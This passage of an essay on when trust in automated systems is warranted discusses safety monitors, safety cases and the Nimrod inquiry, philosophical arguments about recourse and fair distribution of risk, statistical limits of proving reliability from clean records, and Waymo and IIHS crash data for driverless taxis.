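A simple monitor, like the scanner at the crossing, is a partial remedy. Rushby argues that a monitor can be simple enough to have a good chance of being perfect. If the main software misses one person in 10,000 and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both miss a given person is at most the product, 1 in 10 million. A monitor works best when the system can fall back on a harmless state. A taxi can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so it needs a pilot or another system to take over.

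In November 2025, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and opened them to comment for three months, as AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported. According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and AI that assists people or works in a team with them. It therefore doesn't yet provide a way to certify an AI that replaces the pilot. EASA left generative AI and systems that learn by trial and error for later, and planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

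In January 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme for automated vehicles. Independent assessors would review a participating company's safety case and its system for managing safety, but a company with a weak case could decline to take part.

### The Nimrod and paper safety

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had written a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. He found that it was full of errors and missed the key dangers.

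Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* attributes this to a widespread assumption among the people involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the safety case therefore became a matter of paperwork. This also shows the danger of relying on a good record, because the Nimrod's long service discouraged people from looking for the fire risks that eventually destroyed one of the aircraft.

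Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method itself encourages such failures. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), her criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's and include confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. People who write a safety case have to show that the system is safe, so they may collect successful tests when they should be asking how it could kill someone. Leveson has also suggested that regulators who read such a case can start to think like its writers and stop challenging it.

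The first part of her criticism is hard to dismiss. Hobbs (2015) says in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. The engineers who tested the taxi only on people its software had already detected could easily have been sincere.

Defenders answer that the bias is not unique to safety cases. In a 2014 mailing list post, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, the safety engineer Peter Ladkin asked why it doesn't badly affect the FAA's designated representatives, engineers whom the FAA authorises to check compliance but who are employed by the companies they check. Another post to the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, describes companies that presented the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and reports no systematic bias. These are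 experienced people's impressions, and even if they are right, the bias could be equally strong in both systems.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases for relying on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only after finishing the design. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They also point out that critics could question whether any safety activity is worth the cost. That is fair, but it gives a pedestrian no positive reason to trust safety cases.

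The Nimrod accident is better evidence for reforming safety cases than for abolishing them. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave (2009) later welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. But his findings show that an independent adviser is not enough. The adviser must look for what the writers of the safety case missed and be able to hold up approval.

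Bloomfield and Rushby propose having a separate team write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. This is easier than arguing that the system is safe, because a single strong doubt can defeat the safety argument's main claim. Countercases address the bias directly, but when Bloomfield and Rushby proposed them, they had not yet evaluated how useful they were in practice.

Reviewers also can't reduce a safety case to a dependable score. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway tested 12 proposed ways of calculating confidence in such arguments and found that all of them could give implausible results. The pedestrian therefore needs someone competent to read the argument for her, and that person doesn't have to work for the company or the regulator. If the taxi company had published its case and test data, a group representing wheelchair users could have asked how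 the engineers chose the recordings.

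## The view that trust is not warranted without recourse

A pedestrian can do nothing if the taxi fails to detect her, even if its safety case was well reviewed. Some philosophers think this matters however rarely it happens. In its strict form, their view is that trust in a system is warranted only if the people it can harm have recourse. The main arguments come from work on decisions about loans, jobs and welfare benefits, which a person can at least ask someone to reconsider, so it is not obvious that they apply to a crash.

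### Recourse as a robust good

*The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) starts from the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of a robust good, which delivers a simpler benefit both in actual circumstances and across a range of other ways things might have gone. Pettit counts friendship as a robust good. A colleague may do you a favour today because she is in a good mood, but a friend would also do it if she were tired, or if you had just lost your job and could do nothing for her in return. Honesty is also robust, because an honest person tells the truth even when a lie would benefit her. A friend doesn't have to stand by you in every imaginable situation, but we call someone a fair-weather friend if a small change in circumstances would drive her away.

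Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that recourse, too, is a robust good, and that its benefit is the reversal of harmful decisions by algorithms and bureaucracies. Suppose two people get the loans they applied for, but only one of their banks has an office that reliably corrects mistakes. Only that bank's customer has recourse, and she has it even if she never uses it. She has better grounds for trusting the bank's scoring program because she knows that the bank would correct a mistake.

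People also have little reason to plan years ahead if they can't count on getting wrong decisions corrected. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a job, and the job to support a family, so wrongly refusing the loan can ruin the whole plan. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a study of people in New Jersey whose driving licences the state had suspended, often for reasons unrelated to safe driving. It found that 42 per cent lost their jobs, and 45 per cent of those who did could not find another.

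A reliabilist could reply that reliability is already robust, since a reliable taxi would still stop for the pedestrian if she wore a different coat or the road were wet. But recourse covers the cases in which a reliable system still makes an error. If the program misjudges the applicant, recourse gets her the loan in the end, which a low error rate cannot do.

It is less clear that recourse gives people grounds for trust, since it might instead make trust unnecessary. A shopper who can return anything within 30 days may buy from a shop she considers dishonest, though she has to trust whoever enforces her right to a refund. Similarly, the bank's customer has good grounds for trusting the program and the appeals office together, but not necessarily the program alone.

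### What a firm owes people when it cannot predict the risks

Kim and Routledge (2022), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, use consent to connect recourse to trust. A surgeon can describe a routine operation fairly completely before the patient agrees to it, but a firm whose program keeps learning from new data cannot tell a customer everything it will do with her information. Kim and Routledge conclude that her consent is incomplete unless the firm also assures her that it will act properly when something unforeseen happens. Drawing on Holton's account of trust, they argue that trusting a firm is reasonable only if the firm is ready to answer for what it does. Its willingness to explain itself afterwards is evidence of that readiness.

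They argue for two kinds of explanation. One is a remedial explanation, which would tell people whom a firm has harmed what happened and why. When Apple launched a credit card in 2019, one husband received a limit twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm. Without a more specific answer, the wife could not tell what the company should correct or who was responsible.

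Customers should be able to get an updating explanation of how the firm has used their data even if they have no sign of harm, because otherwise some victims would never find out. Kim and Routledge therefore call it naive to trust a company permanently on the grounds that it will pay compensation if anything goes wrong. Trust should change with the evidence, so customers need a way to get new evidence.

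This argument fits the pedestrian badly because she never consented to anything. Kim and Routledge accept that the right to an explanation loses much of its basis where consent is unnecessary. They suggest that the public may still need to know how self-driving cars make decisions to debate policy, and that companies could explain their systems to a trusted third party such as the government. They concede that this may stretch the analogy with informed consent. But it would be strange if a company owed less to the people it endangers without asking than to customers who agreed to its terms, so a better argument for the pedestrian would not start from consent.

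### Planning, accountability and unchecked power

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) starts from institutions that people cannot avoid. In 2009 the schools of Washington, D.C. introduced a model that scored teachers and helped decide whom to fire. Teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the scores, so a fired teacher couldn't show that her score was wrong, and her colleagues couldn't tell what to change to keep their jobs.

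These teachers lacked what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. It includes the ability to have some influence on the rules, plan by them, and hold decision-makers to account when they apply the rules wrongly or unfairly. Planning depends on accountability, because planning far ahead is rational only for people who can be reasonably confident of getting mistakes corrected.

The explanations Vredenburgh has in mind can be quite general. The Australian government used a program that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned $26,000 in six months, then claimed benefits for six months without work. The program would assume the picker had earned $1,000 every fortnight and send a debt notice for benefits the picker was entitled to. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without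 knowing how the program had handled their own files. Vredenburgh adds that institutions should provide free experts and advocates, since few people have the time or knowledge to argue with every institution that affects them. She also points out that people need an appeals process to get a decision overturned, and an explanation to tell whether they should appeal.

Vredenburgh would rule out opaque procedures that distribute harms when the stakes are high and give people no chance to understand how to comply with the rules. The stakes are high for a pedestrian, but if she waits for the signal and uses the crossing, she has complied with every rule, and a taxi that fails to detect her has not misapplied a rule to her. Vredenburgh's argument supports telling the public how the cars should behave at crossings much more than it supports banning detection software that nobody can explain.

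Others doubt that there is a general right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, and Taylor would judge automated decisions by their outcomes. An affected person could accept both views and still want a way to contest the outcome.

One reason to want recourse comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that Pettit has done much to revive. It holds that people are unfree if someone else has unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it, as with a slave whose master is kind. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano quote Condorcet's description of the poor as "delivered up, without defense, to all vexations and all outrages". Lazar makes a related demand in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, that people be able to know about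 and challenge governing power.

A taxi company whose cars have never hit anyone could reprogram them tonight to leave pedestrians less room, so that journeys take less time, and the pedestrians would have no way to object. Republican political theorists would say that these people are already at the company's mercy, whatever it decides. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* gives a similar example of a health insurer that sets premiums with a certified program for predicting illness. A customer may be right to distrust the program even if the insurer never overestimates her risk, because it would profit from doing so.

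This is a real complaint, and a better operating record wouldn't resolve it. Resolving it requires a check on the company's power, but that check need not be an appeal that each pedestrian can bring. A public body would check the company's power if it had to approve the new settings and listened to pedestrians before deciding.

### Whose risk and whose benefit

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) asks when anyone may expose other people to a risk. He imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The managers can either send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90 per cent chance of dying in an explosion, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending him in means 0.9 expected deaths, while releasing the gas means 10. Under standard risk analysis, the managers should therefore send him in, but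 Hansson thinks a rational person might refuse to do so because it would be unfair to the repairman.

Hansson concludes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, though other considerations can override it. Requiring everyone's actual consent would end in stalemate, because each resident of a town could veto everyone else's driving and heating. He instead tries a series of rules, each correcting a fault in the one before.

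| Nobody should face a risk unless… | Result |
|---|---|
| a greater benefit to someone outweighs it | A firm may endanger one person to benefit another |
| a greater benefit to her outweighs it | Residents could stop all traffic, since strangers' driving does them no good |
| she benefits more, either directly or from an arrangement in which several people face the same risk | Drivers may endanger one another, but people cannot exchange different kinds of risk |
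| it is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | One class may do all the dangerous work and be barely better off than outside society |
| that system is also equitable | Hansson's preliminary proposal |

The airline passenger passes this test fairly easily, since she gets a flight in return for her risk. The saver gains if trading programs make his fund's trades cheaper, but he would need to compare that saving with his losses in sudden price falls. A pedestrian who never takes a taxi might gain if driverless cars replace careless human drivers. Whether her share is fair also depends on where the cars run. If a company tested its least proven software in her neighbourhood and sold most of its rides in richer ones, she would have a complaint even if her own risk had fallen slightly.

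Hansson's rule concerns when a risk is acceptable rather than when trust is warranted, and it doesn't mention recourse. But it does require the company to justify exposing this particular pedestrian to the risk, rather than only show that the total benefits exceed the total risks. She can reasonably ask for that justification before anything has happened to her.

### Half the deaths, but different people

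Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has said it has a plan for when one of its cars kills someone, according to Streetsblog USA's *The False 'Trolley Problem' At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025). The philosopher Patrick Lin examined the moral problem of such deaths in *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier* (2013). He supposes that automated cars halve annual road deaths in the United States from 32,000 to 16,000. They might do this by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived.

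Lin defends the cars by arguing that chance largely determines who dies on the road. Nobody deserved to be among the original victims, so replacing some of them with other unlucky people need not violate anyone's rights. He doesn't think anyone has a right never to be the victim of an accident.

This works well if the new deaths fall at random. Among 320 million people, everyone's yearly risk drops from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. The 4,000 people who die were also safer at the start of the year and could have supported the change for their own sakes.

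Now suppose that all 4,000 new deaths occur among 4 million people with impaired mobility. Their risk rises tenfold, to at least 1 in 1,000, while national deaths still fall by half. The change no longer works to their advantage, so it fails Hansson's test. Lin's appeal to bad luck is also weaker here, particularly if the company keeps the cars running despite knowing that its software often fails to detect these people.

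*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes an extreme case in which deaths fall by half but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. Koopman and Widen consider a reduction in total harm necessary but not sufficient. They also cite a 2020 European Commission report recommending that no category of road user face more harm than before, even if total harm falls.

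In a harsher example from Lin, the cars save all 32,000 of the original victims but kill 31,000 other people. If those deaths were random, everyone's risk would still fall by about 3 per cent, yet Lin expects people to hesitate. If they are right to hesitate, they must care about something besides each person's chances, such as whether a company's product caused the deaths.

### When no appeal could help

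A defender of driverless cars can argue that recourse is the wrong thing to demand here, because no tribunal can bring back the 4,000 dead or step in during the second before a collision. A rule against systems without recourse would therefore keep the cars off the road, resulting in a net 16,000 more deaths a year on Lin's figures. Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, warn that low tolerance for accidents with driverless vehicles could delay systems that would substantially reduce the risks. The same rule would also rule out ordinary driving, since nobody can undo a collision with a human driver either.

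Someone who thinks trust requires recourse might answer that the view is about when trust is warranted, not about what should be allowed. A patient with a fatal illness may be wise to take an experimental drug that she has no good grounds to trust. Likewise, a city could be right to allow the taxis even if pedestrians' trust in them was unwarranted. This avoids the objection, but the strict form of the view still seems wrong about Ana, who had read a careful review of the taxis. Telling her that her trust was unwarranted because she couldn't appeal would give her no reason to expect a collision or to cross anywhere else.

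A weaker form of the view is more plausible. It requires that people have recourse against a hazard before it kills someone. Suppose residents notice that taxis keep braking late at one crossing. If their reports can reliably get the cars withdrawn from that crossing until someone has investigated, residents can stop a harmful pattern without the city having to ban the taxis. This recourse would not help the first victim of a fault that gave no warning.

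### Protection built in beforehand

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano themselves describe a different kind of protection. They use a fail-safe nuclear reactor to show that a robust good can belong to an institution or a technical system as well as a person. When the reactor works as designed, it supplies electricity and keeps people safe from radiation, even if a part breaks or an operator makes a mistake. Several layers of alarms and automatic actions push the reactor back towards a stable state.

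The reactor's neighbours cannot appeal against a meltdown, but they don't need to if the safeguards work. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano say that robust goods provide warrant for trust. If so, the neighbours can have warranted trust in the reactor even without recourse. They don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their theory and undermines the claim that recourse is always necessary for warranted trust.

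Designers can do something similar for a pedestrian. The separate scanner at the crossing, for example, protects her when the main software misses her. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, points out that designers can build principles for distributing risk into self-driving vehicles in advance, instead of only judging split-second decisions. They could make a taxi slow down whenever it cannot reliably identify what is ahead, which would delay riders by a few seconds but make people on foot safer. An automatic limit on how many orders a trading program can send could protect the saver from some faults even if he never hears of them.

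For a crash, safeguards are better than any appeal because they work in time. But they cannot fully replace recourse, because they protect people only against the failures they cover, whereas someone with recourse can report a harm that nobody had imagined. Designers also have to decide what counts as a safe state. A taxi that stops whenever it is confused may avoid collisions but block an ambulance or the only ramp a wheelchair user can take.

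The company also controls the safeguards. If riders complained about sudden braking, it could make the scanner less sensitive, and the pedestrian might never find out. The scanner therefore protects her against broken sensors but not against the company's own decisions. Answering the republican complaint would require giving someone outside the company the power to block such a change.

### A say in where the system runs

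Even if the safeguards are excellent and the company cannot remove them, it can still decide which streets its taxis use, at what hours, and how many to send past a school. The people on those streets have no part in the decision, but they bear the remaining risk, the noise and the traffic. Better braking software would not settle whether the taxis should be there. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* notes that distrust can call into question whether automation is desirable in a particular setting at all.

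Vredenburgh describes one way to give people a say. American government agencies proposing certain rules must publish their reasons and invite public comments before deciding. A city could do the same before opening a district to driverless taxis. The reasons would matter as much as the invitation, since residents can't comment usefully on an unexplained plan. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano recommend that panels of affected people and experts decide what changes an algorithm can reasonably require a person to make. A similar panel might have asked how well the taxis detect wheelchair users before the first one drove through the district.

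Giving each resident a veto would bring back Hansson's stalemate. Even a weaker say could make the distribution of risk less fair. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano observe that wealthy people already have more recourse, because they can pay a lawyer to get a parking ticket cancelled. Residents of a rich district might likewise use public hearings to keep the taxis off their own streets and send them through a poorer district. A city would have to look at who bears the risk, as well as who spoke at the hearing.

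The saver would gain little from a hearing of his own. An exchange could consult the public before it admitted a new kind of trading program, but the saver couldn't judge the proposal and would have too little money at stake to study it. One of Vredenburgh's free experts, arguing for thousands of savers at once, would serve him better.

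## How much a record of safe operation can show

A city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis in a district would want to know how often they have hurt people elsewhere. Their operating record, the number of failures over the miles driven, is also the best evidence most affected people will ever get. A pedestrian cannot inspect the software and has probably never seen the safety case, but she can understand "three serious crashes in 271 million miles". How much she can infer from that depends mainly on the rarity of the harm that worries her.

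### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ failures per mile, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that it covers n miles without failing is then:

P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

A system that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of completing a million miles without a failure, and a 5 per cent chance of completing three million. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for the rate gives:

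λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system has had no failures in n miles, hours or crossings, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the rate were any higher, the probability of at least one failure would have been above 95 per cent. A perfect system and a merely good one get the same bound from the same clean record, so the bound is not an estimate of the rate.

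By this rule, a taxi that stopped for all 10,000 pedestrians in a trial might still fail to stop for one in 3,300. If a stock market has gone ten years without a sudden collapse caused by trading programs, a saver can conclude only that such collapses happen less often than about once every three years.

Aviation's target for each catastrophic failure condition is one per billion flight hours. To support that figure from a clean record alone, an airliner system would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure. A single unit running continuously would need about 340,000 years. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 200 years, far longer than any airline keeps an aircraft.

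### Shortcuts to a billion hours

In two 1993 papers, researchers asked whether engineers could avoid this problem for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

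Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement saves almost no testing time. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, removing the first six bugs from a program cut its chance of failing on a given input from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last of these would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

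Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program, so that the majority overrides one that goes wrong. As with backup sensors, the calculation assumes independence. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli point out that the true figure could be once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure, so they could claim a reliability 1,000 times too high without knowing it. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have.

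Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean test. If she starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

So after 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that the system will run for another 1,000 hours without one, but only about a 0.1 per cent chance that it will do so for another million. An observer who is confident after the test that it will run for another million hours must have been nearly that confident before the test began.

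That prior confidence must come from something like the engineers' methods or their success with earlier systems. But if a company's methods have produced ten systems in a row that met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the chance that the eleventh will too at 11 in 12. This is encouraging for most purposes but nowhere near enough for a target of one in a billion. Safety cases have the same problem as operating records, because their evidence seldom supports a figure as low as aviation's.

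Littlewood and Strigini accept that some complex systems are this reliable. Their example is the American telephone network, whose switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But they argue that nobody can know this about a new system until it has been in use for a very long time. They suggest designing the surroundings so that nobody has to depend on near-perfect software. British nuclear guidelines took this approach. They did not allow the assumption that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

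In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found that the basic message of their earlier work was still valid, but denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more hours of operation. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that checks the results can recognise a failure.

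### From test drives to a public record

Driverless cars are easier to assess than autopilots because people accept a much higher failure rate from drivers. In 2016, when Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to drive before their safety could be shown. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

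Proving that the cars were safer than human drivers would take much longer. If their true death rate were 20 per cent below the human one, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing it at the usual standard of evidence. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving them before putting them on sale.

They were right about test drives, but companies have since collected the miles by carrying the public. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The cars added 92 million of those miles in the last six months, excluding Atlanta, which was not in Waymo's count through December 2025. The company could gather this evidence only by exposing pedestrians and other drivers to the cars before anyone knew the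 result. The people who first encountered the taxis did not have this record, which can reassure those who encounter them next year.

### Three serious crashes

Waymo compares its record with a human benchmark, the number of crashes that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 55 fewer crashes in which anyone was seriously injured or killed, or 95 per cent fewer. Its more exact published percentages imply three such crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, compared with about 58 in the human benchmark.

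Chance could easily have made the count two or six instead of three. The standard 95 per cent interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8. If the cars' true average over this distance were 8.8 serious crashes, they would have had three or fewer only one time in 40. Dividing both ends of the interval by 58 puts the cars' rate between 1 and 15 per cent of the benchmark, so the record supports a reduction of at least 85 per cent, if the count and the benchmark are right.

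The count may be too low. Waymo includes a crash in this category only if a police report confirms the severity, and marks the severity as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. The Phoenix figures imply one serious crash, but at least two in the city's suburbs look serious enough. In Tempe in September 2025, a motorcyclist died after hitting the back of an empty Waymo car. In Scottsdale in June 2026, an SUV driver went to hospital with serious injuries after hitting a Waymo car that had stopped at a red light, according to the federal crash report in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The police may have rated the SUV driver's injuries as less severe, or their report may not have arrived. Adding a fourth crash would raise the top of the interval from 15 to 18 per cent of the benchmark, which would hardly affect the conclusion.

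### Deaths

The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. Even if nobody had died in 271.3 million miles, the rule of three would show only that the death rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is roughly the current American average. GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, puts road deaths at more than 36,000 a year, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year.

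People have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In a January 2025 crash in San Francisco, the Waymo car's speed was zero, according to the federal report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) reports that the Waymo car in the Tempe crash was turning right and giving way to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it. A second vehicle ran over the motorcyclist less than a second later and drove off. In August 2026, after the period that Waymo's figures cover, a man in Dallas died after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

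If the first two were the only fatal crashes in the 271.3 million miles, the rate would be 0.7 per 100 million miles, with an interval from about 0.1 to 2.7. On this evidence, Waymo's cars could be far safer than average drivers or more than twice as dangerous. The comparison with the national figure is also loose, because that figure counts deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes, and includes motorways and country roads. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report them separately.

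By Kalra and Paddock's formula, Waymo would need to drive roughly 1.1 billion miles to show that its cars have half the national death rate. At its early 2026 pace, it would reach that total in four or five years, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

None of the descriptions of the three fatal crashes suggests that the Waymo car caused the death. The federal reports also include crashes like one in Miami Beach in July 2026, in which a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist and threw his bicycle into a stationary Waymo. The Machine Record reproduces that report. Counting such crashes is fair when comparing the cars with human drivers, because the human benchmark also includes crashes regardless of fault. It also stops a company from deciding which crashes were someone else's fault. But the count is too high for a pedestrian who wants to know how often the taxis run people over.

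### An outside count

Waymo chose its own methods, so an outside analysis is valuable. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published one based on federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) began with 1,692 records, and removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded about a quarter of these because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving it, or nothing that they would call a crash had happened, as when a car scraped its underside while turning into a car park.

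The remaining 736 crashes still could not be compared with human drivers' crashes, because companies had to report even very minor contact, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes if an airbag had gone off, and usually no if someone complained of pain but left the scene. They judged only 22 per cent of the crashes to be reportable or possibly reportable.

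Waymo's cars accounted for 64 of these crashes while driving about 50 million miles without a human driver. TechSpot gives Waymo's rate as 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Allowing for chance, the true difference could be anywhere between about 60 and 76 per cent. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, close to the company's own figure of 82 per cent for a longer period.

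The agreement is reassuring, but both analyses rely on data from Waymo, which wrote the crash descriptions the researchers read and supplied the mileage. The IIHS study is therefore good evidence that Waymo did not get its result by choosing a convenient method, but weaker evidence that the underlying reports are complete. Waymo does have a reason to report fully, because federal regulators can act against a company that leaves crashes out.

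The results differed widely between cities. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71 per cent below in Los Angeles and 35 per cent below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent above, but the cars had driven little there.

San Francisco is the most puzzling case, because Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes there, its largest reduction in any city. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash, but the benchmark probably matters too. IIHS compared the cars with drivers across the whole urban area, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and crashes are generally more common in dense districts. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while its own cars'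 rates are 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix. Most of the difference between Waymo's percentages for these cities therefore comes from the difference in the human crash rates.

### Crashes without miles

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Federal rules require companies to report their crashes but not their mileage, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* notes that Waymo is the only major operator to publish its driverless mileage voluntarily. The IIHS study found 50 reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, which has since closed its driverless programme, and ten involving cars from Zoox. Fifty crashes would be a terrible record over 5 million miles but a good one over 50 million, and residents of the cities where Cruise operated had no way to find out which was closer to the truth.

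Good evidence about Waymo's cars gives a person almost no information about a rival's, even if the two look alike at a crossing. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that reliability is enough to warrant trust. The firms with the worst records also have the strongest reason to withhold their mileage, so people should be more cautious about a firm that doesn't publish it, although a small firm may simply want to hide its size from competitors.

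Teoh and colleagues add that their method will become impractical, because three researchers had to agree on how to classify hundreds of crash descriptions and the number of crashes will rise with the number of cars. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the present system was not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Since June 2025, companies have reported crashes under thresholds closer to those for human drivers. This should remove some of the sorting, but the mileage data are still missing.

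### Better than which driver?

Waymo's benchmark is the average driver, which includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Kalra and Paddock cite figures that list alcohol as a factor in 41 per cent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 per cent and fatigue in 2.5 per cent. A sober, attentive driver is therefore a harder standard to beat. Waymo says it cannot calculate a comparable crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

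If sober and attentive drivers had half the average rate of serious crashes, they would have had about 29 over Waymo's distance, compared with 58 for average drivers. Waymo's three crashes would then put its rate between 70 and 98 per cent lower than theirs. If their death rate were also half the average, Waymo would need about 550 million miles without a death to show that it matched them, twice the distance needed to match average drivers.

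The right benchmark depends on the decision. A pedestrian shares the street with drunk drivers as well as sober ones, so comparing driverless taxis with the average driver shows whether replacing some of those drivers makes her safer. If a city is choosing between driverless taxis and professional drivers, it should compare the taxis with professionals. Waymo says no public data exist for making that comparison across many kinds of crash.

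The age of the vehicles also matters, because newer cars have better brakes and warning systems. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, that compared insurance claims for its cars with those for human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims, so newer equipment probably explains little of their advantage.

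Unreported crashes have a larger effect on some figures. Government researchers estimate that drivers fail to report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to account for these. Without that correction, the calculated reduction in injury crashes would be 74 per cent instead of 82 per cent. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmark for serious injuries, so any unreported human crashes in that category would make its advantage look smaller than it is.

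Other differences are harder to remove. Both Waymo and IIHS left motorways out of the comparison, so it doesn't show how safe the taxis are at motorway speed. The cities in the data get little snow. Waymo has also not adjusted for the time of day, although crashes are more common per mile late at night. If its cars do an unusually large share of their driving at that time, the benchmark understates how often human drivers would crash in the same conditions.

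### What different people can learn from it

A single percentage combines people in very different positions, but Waymo's figures for crashes with any reported injury can be separated by type. The intervals here account for chance in Waymo's count but not for uncertainty in the expected number.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Involving Waymo cars | 95 per cent interval for the reduction |
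|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 84 to 97 per cent |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 74 to 94 per cent |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 63 to 92 per cent |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 36 to 58 per cent |

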